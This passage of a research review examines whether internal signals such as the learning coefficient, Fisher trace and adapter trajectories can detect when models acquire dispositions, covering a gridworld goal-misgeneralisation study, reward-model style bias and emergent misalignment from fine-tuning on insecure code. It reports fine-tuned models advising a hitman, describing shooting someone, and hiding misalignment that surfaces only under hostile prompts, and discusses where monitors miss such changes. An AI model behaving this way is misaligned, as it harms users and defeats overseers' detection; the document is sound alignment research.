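The factor after r² is the Fisher trace, as they define it. For a given component, it is proportional to the average curvature, so it is higher when small random changes to the component affect the predictions more. They measured r relative to the typical size of the weights in each matrix.

They compared this with each component's causal effect, measured as the KL divergence after setting the component's output to zero. For each component, they calculated a partial rank correlation between the changes in the two quantities from one checkpoint to the next. After removing whatever the loss, the size of the weights and the training step can predict, the correlation is 1 if the two series of changes rank in the same order and 0 if they are unrelated.

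The median correlation over the 144 components was 0.51, and the correlation was positive for 97% of them. Ji and colleagues also repeated the calculation with mismatched pairs, as a check on whether these figures are good evidence that a component's geometry follows its role.

| Changes in a component's Fisher trace compared with changes in | Median partial rank correlation |
|---|---|
| its own causal effect | 0.51 |
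| the median causal effect across the model | 0.50 |
| the causal effect of another component chosen at random | 0.26 |

A component's Fisher trace thus follows the causal effect of a typical component almost as closely as that of its own component, so most of the signal is a trend shared across the model. Part of the signal is specific to each component, since 82% of components' traces matched their own causal effect better than the median of the mismatched series. But the correlation was nearly as high outside the circuit (0.49) as inside it (0.56), so a developer could not have used it to find the 26 components.

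A component's Fisher trace depends on the rest of the network. Earlier layers determine its input, and later layers determine how much its output matters. To separate these influences, Ji and colleagues built hybrid models that combined parts from one checkpoint with the remaining parts from a later one. The component's own weights accounted for only 21% of the changes in its Fisher trace, earlier layers for 35%, and later layers and the remaining parameters for 44%. Late in training, the Fisher trace rose in most components. In the median component, changes in its input accounted for the entire rise, and its new weights alone would have lowered the value. So a change in a head's geometry may be due to changes elsewhere in the network.

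Another measure was specific to each component. Ji and colleagues scaled a component's output slightly up and down and measured the curvature of the resulting KL divergence. Changes in this curvature correlated at 0.97 with changes in the component's own causal effect, but at only 0.12 with the model-wide median. The high correlation is not very surprising, because reducing an output by a fraction of a percent is a very weak ablation. The measure could be a convenient substitute for full ablations, but it provides little evidence about whether the geometry of the weights contains the same information.

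### Why the count of constrained directions misses growth

The LLC, by contrast, is roughly a count of constrained directions. Where the parabola is a good approximation, the localised estimate for a component is

½ × the sum over all directions of sμ/(1 + sμ)

where s becomes larger when the sampling favours low losses more strongly or when the localisation is weaker. If s is small, every term is close to sμ, and the estimate is just s times the Fisher trace. If s is large, any direction with a curvature well above 1/s adds about a half, however steep it is, so the estimate becomes a count.

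The difference matters once a component has started to work. When s is one million, the two measures respond to changes in the curvature of one direction as follows.

| Change in curvature | Increase in Fisher trace | Increase in count |
|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 0.0001 | 0.00005 | 0.495 |
| From 0.0001 to 0.001 | 0.00045 | 0.004 |

The count rises when a direction begins to matter, then hardly changes as the direction becomes ten times as steep. Ji and colleagues found this pattern in Pythia-1B. Changes in the count had a correlation of 0.47 with changes in causal effect for components outside the bracket circuit, but only 0.09 for the 26 components in it. The influence of those 26 components grew along directions that already affected the predictions, so the Fisher trace rose with it and the count did not. A monitor based on the count might detect that a mechanism has begun to form, but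 it could miss the later growth that turns an occasional behaviour into a tendency, as the mechanism goes from a minor influence on the model's answers to a dominant one.

The count also depends on s. If there were a clear gap between constrained and free directions, the estimate would level off as s increased, but in Pythia-1B it rose about fourfold for every tenfold increase in s. Terms beyond the quadratic one, which matter in the theory's special cases of degenerate losses such as w⁴, typically made up about 0.03% of the estimate when the disturbances were small enough to preserve the model's predictions.

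### Why standard sampling goes too far

Ji and colleagues computed the curvatures directly because the usual sampler, SGLD, failed. They had defined a region in which a disturbed model still counts as the same model. Inside it, the KL divergence is at most 0.02, the accuracy changes by at most two percentage points, and the loss and weights stay within similar limits. They then ran SGLD, with the settings of a standard software library, on five components and on the full model, at four checkpoints each. None of the 48 runs ended inside the region.

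The noise causes the trouble. With a step size of 0.00001, the noise alone moves each weight by about √(160 × 0.00001), or 0.04, over 160 steps. The localisation is supposed to pull the weights back, but at a strength of 100 it removes only 0.05% of the displacement per step. In the median run, the weights ended up about three times their typical size away from where they started. A single head has 2 million weights, so together these movements produce a different model.

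At that distance, the estimates are no longer meaningful. Under the standard settings, the sampler in effect fine-tuned the model on the test strings, so the average loss fell below the loss at the checkpoint and the estimate was negative in at least 21 of the 24 cases. With the settings from Ji and colleagues' earlier sweep, which gave the loss much less influence, the loss of the full final model rose from 1.4 to 10.6, close to the 10.8 of a model that guesses evenly among all tokens.

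Stronger localisation doesn't solve the problem. Keeping the weights within 5% of their typical size would require a strength of about 700,000. At that strength, the pull towards the checkpoint overwhelms the loss, so the samples are random points around the checkpoint, and averaging the loss over them gives the Fisher trace again.

This does not invalidate the results from small transformers, where Hoogland and colleagues had checked their sampler for several kinds of failure. Even in Pythia-1B, LLC estimates from the distant samples carried some information. They rose over training along with the accuracy of a probe for the distance to the last open bracket, with a partial correlation of 0.46. For changes between neighbouring checkpoints, however, the correlation was only 0.02, so the estimates shared a long-term trend with the probe but did not help to show when its accuracy rose. Anyone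 using LLC curves to monitor a large model would first have to show that the sampler stays near that model's weights.

### Shared work and natural text

Measuring one component at a time also causes a problem when several components do the same job. Ji and colleagues illustrate this with the function a + b − ab, which equals 1 when a and b are both 1. If either parameter stays at 1, the value remains 1 however the other changes. Each parameter alone therefore seems to have no effect and no constraint, but setting both to zero changes the value to 0.

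The eight heads in Pythia-1B's first layer behaved somewhat like this. At step 32,000, removing all eight lowered the model's preference for the right bracket over a wrong one by 2.80 logits (the scores the model converts into probabilities). The effects of removing each head on its own added up to only 0.08. During training, the sum of the heads' Fisher traces followed the sum of these separate effects, but not the effect of removing the whole group. Changes in the summed traces and changes in the group effect had a correlation of only 0.03. The relative contributions of heads also changed during training. Of three heads in a middle layer, one contributed most at step 1,000, another at step 3,000, and the third at the end.

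The results also depended on the text. Ji and colleagues ranked all 144 components of the finished model by an LLC estimate that stays close to the checkpoint, and again by causal effect. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.64 on the artificial strings. On brackets in natural text, the correlation was 0.16, and it was slightly negative among the attention heads alone.

Part of this fall may come from the smaller sample, since there were 177 scored brackets in the natural text and 5,493 in the artificial strings. The researchers had also identified the circuit only on artificial strings, although it matters on natural text too, where removing the record of open brackets lowered accuracy from 83.6% to 58.2%. The strength of the ablation did not cause the fall, because the correlation was almost as low, at 0.19, when they reduced each output by only 1%.

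The unit of distance did make a difference. When Ji and colleagues disturbed every weight by the same absolute amount, rather than in proportion to the typical size of the weights in its matrix, the correlations rose to 0.86 on the artificial strings and 0.56 on natural text. So the geometry might be more informative than the first figures suggest. But Ji and colleagues needed the ablations to tell which unit worked better, and a developer who has to run the ablations anyway gains little from the geometry.

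The study also does not show whether geometry or causal effect changes first. It compares changes in the two over the same interval, usually 1,000 steps, so it can show only whether they change together.

### Bias in a reward model

The experiments so far concern abilities such as copying, counting and matching brackets. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) applies susceptibilities to something closer to a disposition. It studies a reward model, which scores a language model's answers during reinforcement learning. Reward models tend to give higher scores to long answers with elaborate formatting, even when the content is wrong, and a language model trained on those scores can learn to exploit this.

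The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter reward model, based on Google's Gemma 2, on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. They measured its bias with RM-Bench, which presents correct and incorrect answers in different styles. The correct answer is longer or more heavily formatted in the Easy part, the styles match in the Normal part, and the wrong answer has the more elaborate style in the Hard part. The model got 87.6% right on Easy but 42.4% on Hard, which is worse than guessing. If it judged only content, it would do equally well on all three parts.

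Here the susceptibilities connect training pairs with behaviour, where the earlier ones connected tokens with heads. For each pair, they estimate how the loss on each part of the benchmark would change if that pair counted for more in training. The method, which its developers call patterning, has four steps:

1. Train the reward model on the original data.
2. Disturb its weights around the trained checkpoint to estimate the susceptibilities.
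3. Calculate a weight for every training pair that should raise the loss on Easy and lower it on Hard.
4. Train again on the reweighted data.

The accuracies below are averages over five seeds. One version used the benchmark's three parts as targets, and the other divided each part into five subjects, for fifteen targets.

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
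|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Reweighted, three targets | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Reweighted, fifteen targets | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With three targets, accuracy rose by 14.2 points on Hard, fell by 14.0 on Easy, and hardly changed on Normal. The model judged content about as well as before when style gave no clue, but it relied much less on style. This is a fairly clean example of changing a tendency without changing a related ability. The weights were aimed at RM-Bench, so the small losses on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, are a useful check for side effects.

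Wang and colleagues could also inspect the weights. The first version did badly on safety questions that a model ought to answer. They traced most of this failure to a small class of training pairs, and an ablation confirmed this. Weights calculated on the 9-billion-parameter model also reduced bias in Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters and, to some extent, in a Llama model. Signals from inside one model can therefore be useful for others, at least when they describe the effect of the data.

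Patterning also relies on SGLD, so the sampling failure in Pythia-1B raises doubt about what these susceptibilities measure. The retraining provides evidence that doesn't depend on resolving this, because the weights the sampler produced changed the bias in the intended direction.

However, the susceptibilities all come from one trained checkpoint, and the researchers already knew about the model's bias and could measure it. The results therefore don't show when the preference for long answers formed, or whether it formed gradually. To find out, researchers could repeat the calculation on checkpoints saved during the first training run. Comparing the susceptibilities at each checkpoint with the gap between Easy and Hard, a sensitive measure of the bias in behaviour, would show whether the susceptibilities changed before the behaviour did.

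## A reinforcement-learning agent in a gridworld

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* tracks its agents throughout training, unlike the study of the reward model, and uses the local learning coefficient (LLC) as the internal signal. Most of these agents head for the wrong place during part of training, so the study comes closer than the earlier ones to showing a goal change.

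### From loss to regret

The agent's policy, determined by a neural network with parameters w, gives the probability of each action in each situation. The return of an episode is the reward the agent collects in it, with later rewards counting for less. An agent that reaches its goal in T steps gets a return of γ^(T−1), where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.98, the return is 0.83 for ten steps and 0.68 for twenty.

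Regret is the best achievable average return minus the average return of the agent's policy, or G(w) = R_max − R(w). If the shortest route takes ten steps, an agent that takes twenty has a regret of 0.15, and one that never arrives has a regret of 0.83.

The theory replaces the loss with regret in the free energy formula:

F = nG + λ log n

where G is the regret estimated from n episodes and λ is the LLC of the regret. As with the loss, a Bayesian learner's switch to a better policy should typically lower the regret and raise the LLC.

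The main theorem depends on several assumptions:

- No possible episode earns more than the best average return from its starting position. This holds if the environment is deterministic and the network can represent an optimal policy. It can fail when luck is involved. If the best available bet pays 1 or 0 with equal probability, the best average return is 0.5, but a lucky episode earns 1.
- Near a policy that is only locally optimal, sampled differences in regret must not be too noisy. Their mean square can be at most a constant times the true difference. The first assumption guarantees this only for policies that are optimal overall.
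- The parameters stay within a bounded region, and the rewards, the environment and the network are smooth enough to write as power series.

The condition on noise matters for alignment because a bad policy that training settles on would be only locally optimal, and researchers would have to check whether the condition holds for that policy. The network in the experiment also fails the smoothness condition, since its ReLU units have a kink at zero. The researchers use the theorem to make predictions about ordinary training, but they say its exact relation to gradient descent is unknown.

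### Opposing staircases

The environment is an open grid of 11 × 11 cells with a wall around it. The agent is a mouse in one cell, and its goal is a piece of cheese in another. The mouse can move up, down, left or right, and the episode ends when it reaches the cheese or runs out of time. This is a simplified version of an environment from *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which studies agents that learn the wrong goal.

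The cheese is in a random cell in a fraction α of the training layouts and in the top-left corner in the rest. The main experiment used α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, with 25 runs that differed only in their random seed.

The network has about 200,000 parameters, in 15 convolutional layers followed by a few fully connected ones. It receives the grid as an image and outputs a probability for each move. The training algorithm, REINFORCE, makes each action more likely in proportion to the return that followed it. Each training step used 9,600 copies of the environment in parallel. Because the mouse and cheese can be arranged in only 14,520 ways, the researchers could calculate the regret exactly.

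In 23 of the 25 runs, the agent went through all three phases below. The LLC estimates are averages from 23 runs with slightly different settings (α = 0.68 and γ = 0.975).

| Phase | Policy | LLC estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 31 |
| 2 | Moves only up or left, and goes through the cheese if it lies that way | 107 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 562 |

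Regret stays nearly flat within each phase and drops sharply between phases. The LLC jumps up at the same transitions. The researchers call the two curves "opposing staircases", a pattern the theory predicts. The LLC's rise per unit of regret differed between the two transitions, so the LLC is not just regret in other units. The overall size of the weights rose steadily, without steps.

The LLC rises during the transitions, so it gives no clear advance warning of them. The training settings alone were already a good predictor of the first transition. The researchers fitted the number of steps from phase 1 to phase 2 with

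steps = −180 + 688α + 15.1/(1 − γ)

and the error was never more than 9.1%. For the main settings, the formula gives about 990 steps. An internal signal would have to improve on this to be useful as a forecast.

Four of the five researchers later studied the same kind of agent in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026), which measured the LLC of each part of the network separately. In phase 1, when the policy ignores the image, most of the LLC came from the last two layers. In phase 2, the convolutional layers became the main source as the agent began to use the position of the cheese.

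They also found that a sign of the later change to cheese-seeking appeared while the agents were still in phase 1. They measured the susceptibility of each part of the network to each starting position, which shows how that part's LLC would change if the position became more common. Two small groups of positions stood out from similar ones. In one group, the mouse is in the top row and the cheese is just below the top-left corner. In the other, the mouse is in the left column and the cheese is just to the right of the corner. A mouse that drifts into the corner is one step from the cheese, so an occasional stray move probably earns a reward.

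To test whether these positions mattered, Elliott and colleagues removed them from training. Only 67 of 100 agents then reached phase 3, compared with 96 of 105 in ordinary training and 89 of 100 when the researchers removed the mirror-image positions instead. So the positions identified by the internal measurement did help to change the agent's behaviour later. This is better causal evidence than a matching pair of curves, but a developer couldn't use it to predict when behaviour will change in a particular run.

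### Complexity falls while the policy stays the same

During phase 3, the LLC estimate drifted down in every run, while the policy and the regret barely changed. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* interprets this as training simplifying how the agent represents a policy it already has.

Elliott and colleagues tried to find out what was becoming simpler. At the start of phase 3, the starting positions formed two clusters with different susceptibilities. One contained the layouts with the cheese above the mouse, to its left, or both, which the phase 2 policy already handled, and the other contained the rest. They suggest that the network had kept a simple routine from phase 2 and added a more complex one for the new cases. The clusters then moved closer together as the LLC fell. In ten runs, the rank correlation with the training step was −0.99 for the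 LLC and −0.96 for the distance between clusters, but only −0.49 for the average curvature of the regret.

Another test complicates this account. Elliott and colleagues pushed the network's activations towards those for a layout with the cheese on the opposite side of the mouse, and measured how strong a push it took to stop the mouse heading for the real cheese. It took a stronger push when the cheese was above or to the left. If the two routines were merging, this gap should have shrunk during phase 3. With α = 0.5, it grew from 0.11 to 0.18 in agents that had gone through phase 2. Agents that had skipped phase 2 had no such routine to carry over, but their gap was larger and also grew, from 0.19 to 0.30.

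The LLC may also be falling simply because the agent assigns more probability to the right move, which it already preferred. If the right move's score exceeds the others by 5, the chance of a wrong move is roughly proportional to e^−5. If the margin grows to 10, that chance becomes about 150 times smaller, and a small disturbance of the weights raises the regret much less. The estimated LLC would then fall even if the network's internal routines stayed the same. The steady growth of the weights would fit this explanation.

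### Why training might settle on a simpler goal

Theoretical guarantees of alignment usually assume that training gets close to an optimal policy. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* argues that this can fail for a reason other than poor optimisation. After a limited number of episodes, a Bayesian learner can prefer a policy that is simpler but less aligned. It does so when

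δλ > (n / log n) × δG

where δλ is the amount by which the worse policy's LLC is lower, and δG is the amount by which its regret is higher.

The researchers connect this to goal misgeneralisation. They cite *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which demonstrated the problem in game-like environments and suggested that it comes mainly from a bias towards simplicity.

In a small example, one agent has stopped at phase 2 and another has reached phase 3. The mouse starts in the middle of the grid. If the cheese is in the top-left corner, both agents reach it in ten steps and get 0.83. If the cheese is three cells to the right, the phase 3 agent reaches it in three steps and gets 0.96. The phase 2 agent goes to the corner, stays there and gets nothing.

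The phase 2 policy has an average regret of about 0.62 over all random layouts. In training, only a share α of the layouts are random, so its regret is 0.62α. If the LLC of the cheese-seeking policy is higher by 200, the inequality gives the following tipping points.

| Share of random layouts (α) | Regret of the phase 2 policy | Episodes before a Bayesian learner prefers cheese-seeking |
|---|---|---|
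| 0.6 | 0.37 | 4,500 |
| 0.01 | 0.0062 | 420,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.00062 | 5 million |
| 0 | 0 | Never |

When the cheese is always in the corner, going to the cheese and going to the corner are both optimal policies, and the agent keeps the simpler one however long it trains. Avoiding this requires changing the training data or the objective. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that more varied training environments can reduce the problem.

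*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proposes changing the training objective to minimise the worst-case expected regret. At α = 0.001, the phase 2 policy has a tiny average regret, but its regret is 1 in a layout with the cheese immediately to the right of the mouse. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately maximises the average return, but not when it approximately minimises the worst-case expected regret. In its experiments, regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training on random layouts, although they didn't always find the minimax policy. This approach needs no internal signal, but training must include layouts that separate the two goals.

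The inequality explains the actual runs much less convincingly. With α = 0.6, it predicts the switch at a few thousand episodes, fewer than the agents saw in a single training step. Yet only 35% of Elliott and colleagues' ordinary runs had reached phase 3 by step 5,000. The LLC can't exceed half the number of parameters, or about 100,000 here, so even the largest possible LLC gap would delay the switch by only about 4 million episodes, or roughly 420 steps. Most of the delay must therefore come from how gradient descent moves through parameter space.

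The tipping point also depends on the units of reward. Dividing every reward by 1,000 leaves the best policy and the LLCs unchanged, but it makes δG 1,000 times smaller and delays the switch accordingly. The argument shows that a preference for simplicity could favour a worse goal, but a developer cannot use it to work out how much training would be enough.

### Whether a misaligned goal formed

In phase 2, the mouse goes to the corner even when the cheese is elsewhere, which looks like the formation of a wrong goal but could also be a lack of skill. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) separates goal misgeneralisation from capability misgeneralisation, in which an agent acts incompetently in a new setting. On an open grid, an agent that seeks the corner follows the same paths as one that has never learned to move down or right. Inner walls could distinguish them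 if the way to the corner first led downwards, because only the agent seeking the corner would take it.

The failure was also easy to see in training. The cheese lies above the mouse, to its left, or both in 29% of random layouts, so with α = 0.6 a phase 2 agent reaches it in about 57% of training episodes and has high regret. The agent then switched to the intended goal, which was the clearest change of goal in these runs.

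The researchers came closer to detecting a hidden difference when they estimated the LLC using only layouts with the cheese in the corner. The policies of phases 2 and 3 both have zero regret on these layouts, so regret can't distinguish them, just as scores in the red-cross mazes couldn't distinguish agents following colour from agents following shape. In the 23 runs with α = 0.68, the average LLC estimate still rose from 103 in phase 2 to 246 in phase 3, so the LLC can differ between two policies that do equally well on the test data. However, the phase 3 estimates had a standard deviation of 149, so a single estimate would often be ambiguous. Testing the agent on one layout with the cheese on the right would take less work and give a clearer result.

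The downward drift in phase 3 is not evidence of a new goal. Training covered every possible arrangement of mouse and cheese, and the agent was close to optimal across them, so there was no unfamiliar layout where a different goal could become visible. A monitor that treated any large change in the LLC as a warning would have raised a false alarm in every run. Agents also differed internally without a matching difference in behaviour when the cheese was always in a random cell. Of 101 such agents, 79% developed unusual susceptibilities for one or two directions, which varied with the seed, although all directions are equivalent in the task.

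### What a language model experiment would have to add

To show that the LLC can detect a misaligned disposition, researchers would need a training task in which the intended and unintended dispositions earn the same reward, and separate situations in which they lead to different actions. They would also need comparison runs that end with the intended disposition. At each checkpoint, they could compare the LLC with a sensitive measure of behaviour, such as the probability the model assigns to the unintended action.

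Some of the theory would carry over easily. Nobody knows the best achievable return on an open-ended task, but it cancels out of the LLC estimate, which depends only on how much the return falls when researchers disturb the weights. Random rewards are a bigger problem because if a grader sometimes gives a poor answer a high score, an episode can earn more than the best average return, which violates the theorem's main assumption.

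Compute may be the hardest obstacle to applying this method to language models. For each checkpoint of the 200,000-parameter agent, the researchers ran five sampling chains of 6,000 steps, with 4,800 layouts per step. That is 144 million layouts and about five hours of GPU time. A language model has to generate a whole answer, or a long series of actions, for every episode. Following the LLC of its regret through training would require an estimator that uses much less compute.

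## The onset of emergent misalignment during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning experiments on language models provide much of what the gridworld study lacked. Researchers train a chat model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with security flaws. A model that has learned only to write insecure code would fit these examples as well as one that has become generally malicious, but the two would answer unrelated questions differently. Researchers also train a model on secure code in a matching run for comparison. Broad misbehaviour after the narrow training is called emergent misalignment.

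### From insecure code to violent advice

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) discovered the effect in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose solutions contained security flaws. According to laSexta's *Los humanos deberían ser esclavizados por la IA*, a Spanish news report on the study, the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. It advised a user who was fed up with her husband to consider hiring a hitman.

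The 20% rate depends heavily on which questions are asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that it comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and found large differences even among the eight. When asked for its wish, the insecure-code model scored 32 percentage points lower on alignment than a model trained on secure code, but it scored only 2 points lower on the question about the husband.

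Emergent misalignment resembles a disposition much more than copying or bracket matching does. The training examples contain no advice about marriage, and the original model could presumably have written misaligned answers already. Fine-tuning changes how often the model gives them on many topics at once.

But a higher rate of misaligned answers can have other causes. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, fine-tuned models on harmless data that expressed unusual aesthetic or scatological preferences. On the same eight questions, 5.9% and 4.5% of the coherent answers were misaligned. A rate of around 5% therefore doesn't show whether a model has acquired a malicious character or has just lost some of its earlier safety training.

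The eight questions can also miss real changes. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, with 3,202 test items in all. They left out items on the same subject as the training data. If a model misbehaves at rate r before fine-tuning and r′ afterwards, the change is

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

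so 0 means no change and 1 means that the model now misbehaves every time. If deception rises from 50% to 65.5%, for example, Δ is 0.31. That was the average change in deception after training on misaligned maths answers, yet these models gave no misaligned answers to the original eight questions. The models trained on insecure code also scored zero on them, although discrimination had risen by 0.18. Deception was the largest change for nine of the 13 datasets, but the rate on the eight questions explained only 28% of its variation.

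### Training a small addition to the weights

Most of these experiments use LoRA, which stands for low-rank adaptation. As *LoRA* (2021) describes it, the method freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small addition to each chosen layer. If a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, the fine-tuned layer computes

Wx + BAx

where only B and A change during training. (Implementations also multiply the second term by a fixed scale.) *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of trained parameters as r × (inputs + outputs), where r is the rank. For a matrix with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, which has about 16.8 million entries, the savings are large.

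| Rank of the addition | Trained parameters | Share of the full matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,192 | 0.05% |
| 8 | 65,536 | 0.4% |
| 32 | 262,144 | 1.6% |

At rank 1, A and B are two vectors, a and b, and the addition is b multiplied by the number a·x. The vector a determines how strongly the addition responds to an input, and b determines what it adds. If a·x is 2, the layer adds 2b to its output, and if a·x is 0, it adds nothing.

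The original weights are frozen, so everything the model learns in fine-tuning is in the added weights, called adapters. Saving the adapters every few steps gives researchers a complete and compact record of the change.

### Behavioural tests at every checkpoint

Schreiber and Goldstein used such records to find out when misalignment appears. They fine-tuned 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters on insecure code, using rank-32 adapters and two random seeds. They also trained each model on secure code. Each run took about 40 steps, and they saved a checkpoint roughly every five.

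In the test, the models completed 240 unfinished sentences on subjects such as deception, power and harm, three times each, and another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun and then shooting them.

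Schreiber and Goldstein counted a run as misaligned if the insecure-code model scored significantly lower than the secure-code model. Two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, met this criterion with both seeds, and three others met it with one seed. For each of these seven runs, they looked for the latest checkpoint at which the insecure-code and secure-code models' scores did not differ significantly, and measured how much of the insecure-coding skill the model had learned by then.

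| Model | Seed | Last checkpoint without significant misalignment | Task learned by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100 | Step 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 200 | Step 8 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 200 | Step 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 100 | Step 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 200 | Step 12 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 200 | Step 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 200 | Step 28 | 87.2% |

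On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before misalignment appeared. In five of the seven runs, a developer could have stopped early, kept at least 90% of the skill and avoided significant misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment comes from training for too long. Although it appears after most of the task is learned, this isn't always late in the run. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the model with the largest effect, it appeared after only a fifth of the steps.

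The last checkpoint without a significant difference may not be free of misalignment. With its other seed, Llama-3.1-70B finished 0.99 points below its secure-code counterpart and was counted as unaffected because the p-value was 0.051, while Qwen3-235B finished 1.02 points below its counterpart and was counted as misaligned. Since the search ran backwards from the end of training, an earlier checkpoint could also have shown a significant difference.

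The effect was stronger in larger models, with a correlation of 0.67 between model size and the gap in scores. That correlation depends mostly on the few models above 200 billion parameters. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size, but their largest model had 70 billion parameters, so the two results are compatible.

### Where early stopping fails

Early stopping worked much less well when Schreiber and Goldstein trained the models on reckless medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned, and none had a safe checkpoint after step 4. By the last safe checkpoint, training had achieved an average of only 39% of its eventual reduction in loss, and none of the 11 models with a safe checkpoint had reached 90%. These figures use training loss instead of a direct test of the skill, so they aren't strictly comparable with those for code. The misalignment test also includes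 sentences about human safety, which overlap with medical advice, so some of the early misalignment may be the behaviour the models were being trained to learn.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment increased as the training loss fell in most of their experiments. They then trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, which control the size of the training steps over the run. They looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower loss and better alignment than the other. Some pairs seemed to qualify, but the advantage shrank as the researchers sampled more answers, so they found no schedule that clearly separated learning to give risky financial advice from becoming broadly misaligned.

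The two studies don't necessarily conflict. A model may write insecure code almost every time while its training loss is still falling, for instance because it is still learning to match the style of the examples. Misalignment could grow as the loss falls further and still come after most of the useful skill. With financial or medical advice, the harmful lesson is probably much closer to the task. Pulzo's *Investigan el comportamiento de la IA por sugerir matar maridos*, a Colombian news article, reports that Betley's team also found the narrow skill and the broad harm hard to separate.

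Longer training can defeat other defences too. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) constrains selected internal features during fine-tuning to prevent misalignment. This worked well for one pass over the data, but misalignment eventually returned when training continued.

Stopping early can also hide a tendency instead of preventing it. Schreiber and Goldstein tested their models with system prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour. The early-stopped Qwen3-235B had passed the ordinary test, but under three of these prompts 43–48% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 52–53% for the fully trained version and 21–27% for the version trained on secure code.

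The result was different for DeepSeek-V3.1, whose early-stopped version gave misaligned answers 45% of the time when told to be evil, compared with 36% for the secure-code version and 74% for the fully trained one. Schreiber and Goldstein infer that early stopping prevented the misalignment from forming in DeepSeek-V3.1 but only suppressed its expression in Qwen3-235B. That model seems to have acquired the disposition before the standard test could detect it.

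### What an internal signal would have to add

Schreiber and Goldstein found the onset with behavioural tests alone. They sampled 720 completions per checkpoint, so testing eight checkpoints in both the insecure-code and secure-code runs takes about 11,500 short completions. Anyone who can fine-tune a model with hundreds of billions of parameters can also generate that many. An internal signal is therefore useful only if it appears earlier than these tests detect the onset, takes less compute or detects tendencies that they miss.

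An earlier warning would help little in a run this short, because a developer who finds misalignment at step 12 can go back to step 8. It would matter more in a long reinforcement-learning run, where going back could waste weeks of computation.

A better argument for a signal computed from the adapter is that it needs no generated answers or grader. It also might not need a comparison run for every new dataset, although researchers would need some comparison runs to measure how often it gives false alarms.

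The best argument for internal signals is probably that they could catch changes that behavioral tests miss. The hidden misalignment in Qwen3-235B appeared only under hostile prompts, and the usual eight questions missed most of the changes in deception. Schreiber and Goldstein also found 15 runs in which either alignment or performance on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, declined, but only five of these runs showed both declines. In two runs, truthfulness declined before the model had learned 6% of the task.

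Zhang and colleagues recorded a model's activations on test questions before fine-tuning and used them to predict how harmless the answers to each question would be afterwards. The predictions explained between 20% and 50% of the variation between questions. They don't show when misalignment forms, but a developer could use them to improve coverage by choosing which questions to ask at each checkpoint.

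### A turn in the adapter's path

Another proposed signal comes from the adapter's weights. Each adapter vector moves through parameter space during training, and a sudden turn in its path might mark when the model starts to learn something more general.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tried to repeat a result from *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025). In *An Emergent Mirage*, they write that the earlier team used a single rank-1 adapter to make a model misaligned, and reported a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behaviour, accompanied by a transition in the adapter's path.

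To measure a turn at step t, Rao and colleagues take the adapter vector v at that step, five steps earlier and five steps later. They then compute

cosine = (v₋₅ − v) · (v₊₅ − v) / (|v₋₅ − v| × |v₊₅ − v|)

where the first difference points back to where the vector came from and the second points to where it goes next. Suppose that a vector with two entries was at (0, 0) five steps ago and is now at (3, 0).

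| Position five steps later | Path | Backward difference | Forward difference | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 0) | Straight on | (−3, 0) | (3, 0) | −9/9 = −1 |
| (3, 3) | Right-angle turn | (−3, 0) | (0, 3) | 0/9 = 0 |
| (0, 0) | Complete reversal | (−3, 0) | (−3, 0) | 9/9 = +1 |

Gentler turns give values in between, such as −0.5 for a 60-degree turn. If a vector normally moves in a nearly straight line, its cosine stays close to −1 and spikes when the vector turns suddenly.

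The measure takes little compute, but it always detects a turn late because it requires the vector from five steps later. It also doesn't account for how far the vector moved. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random movements are almost always close to perpendicular, so a vector that only jitters gives a cosine near 0, just as a sharp turn does. Rao and colleagues reduced this problem by excluding movements shorter than 0.0035.

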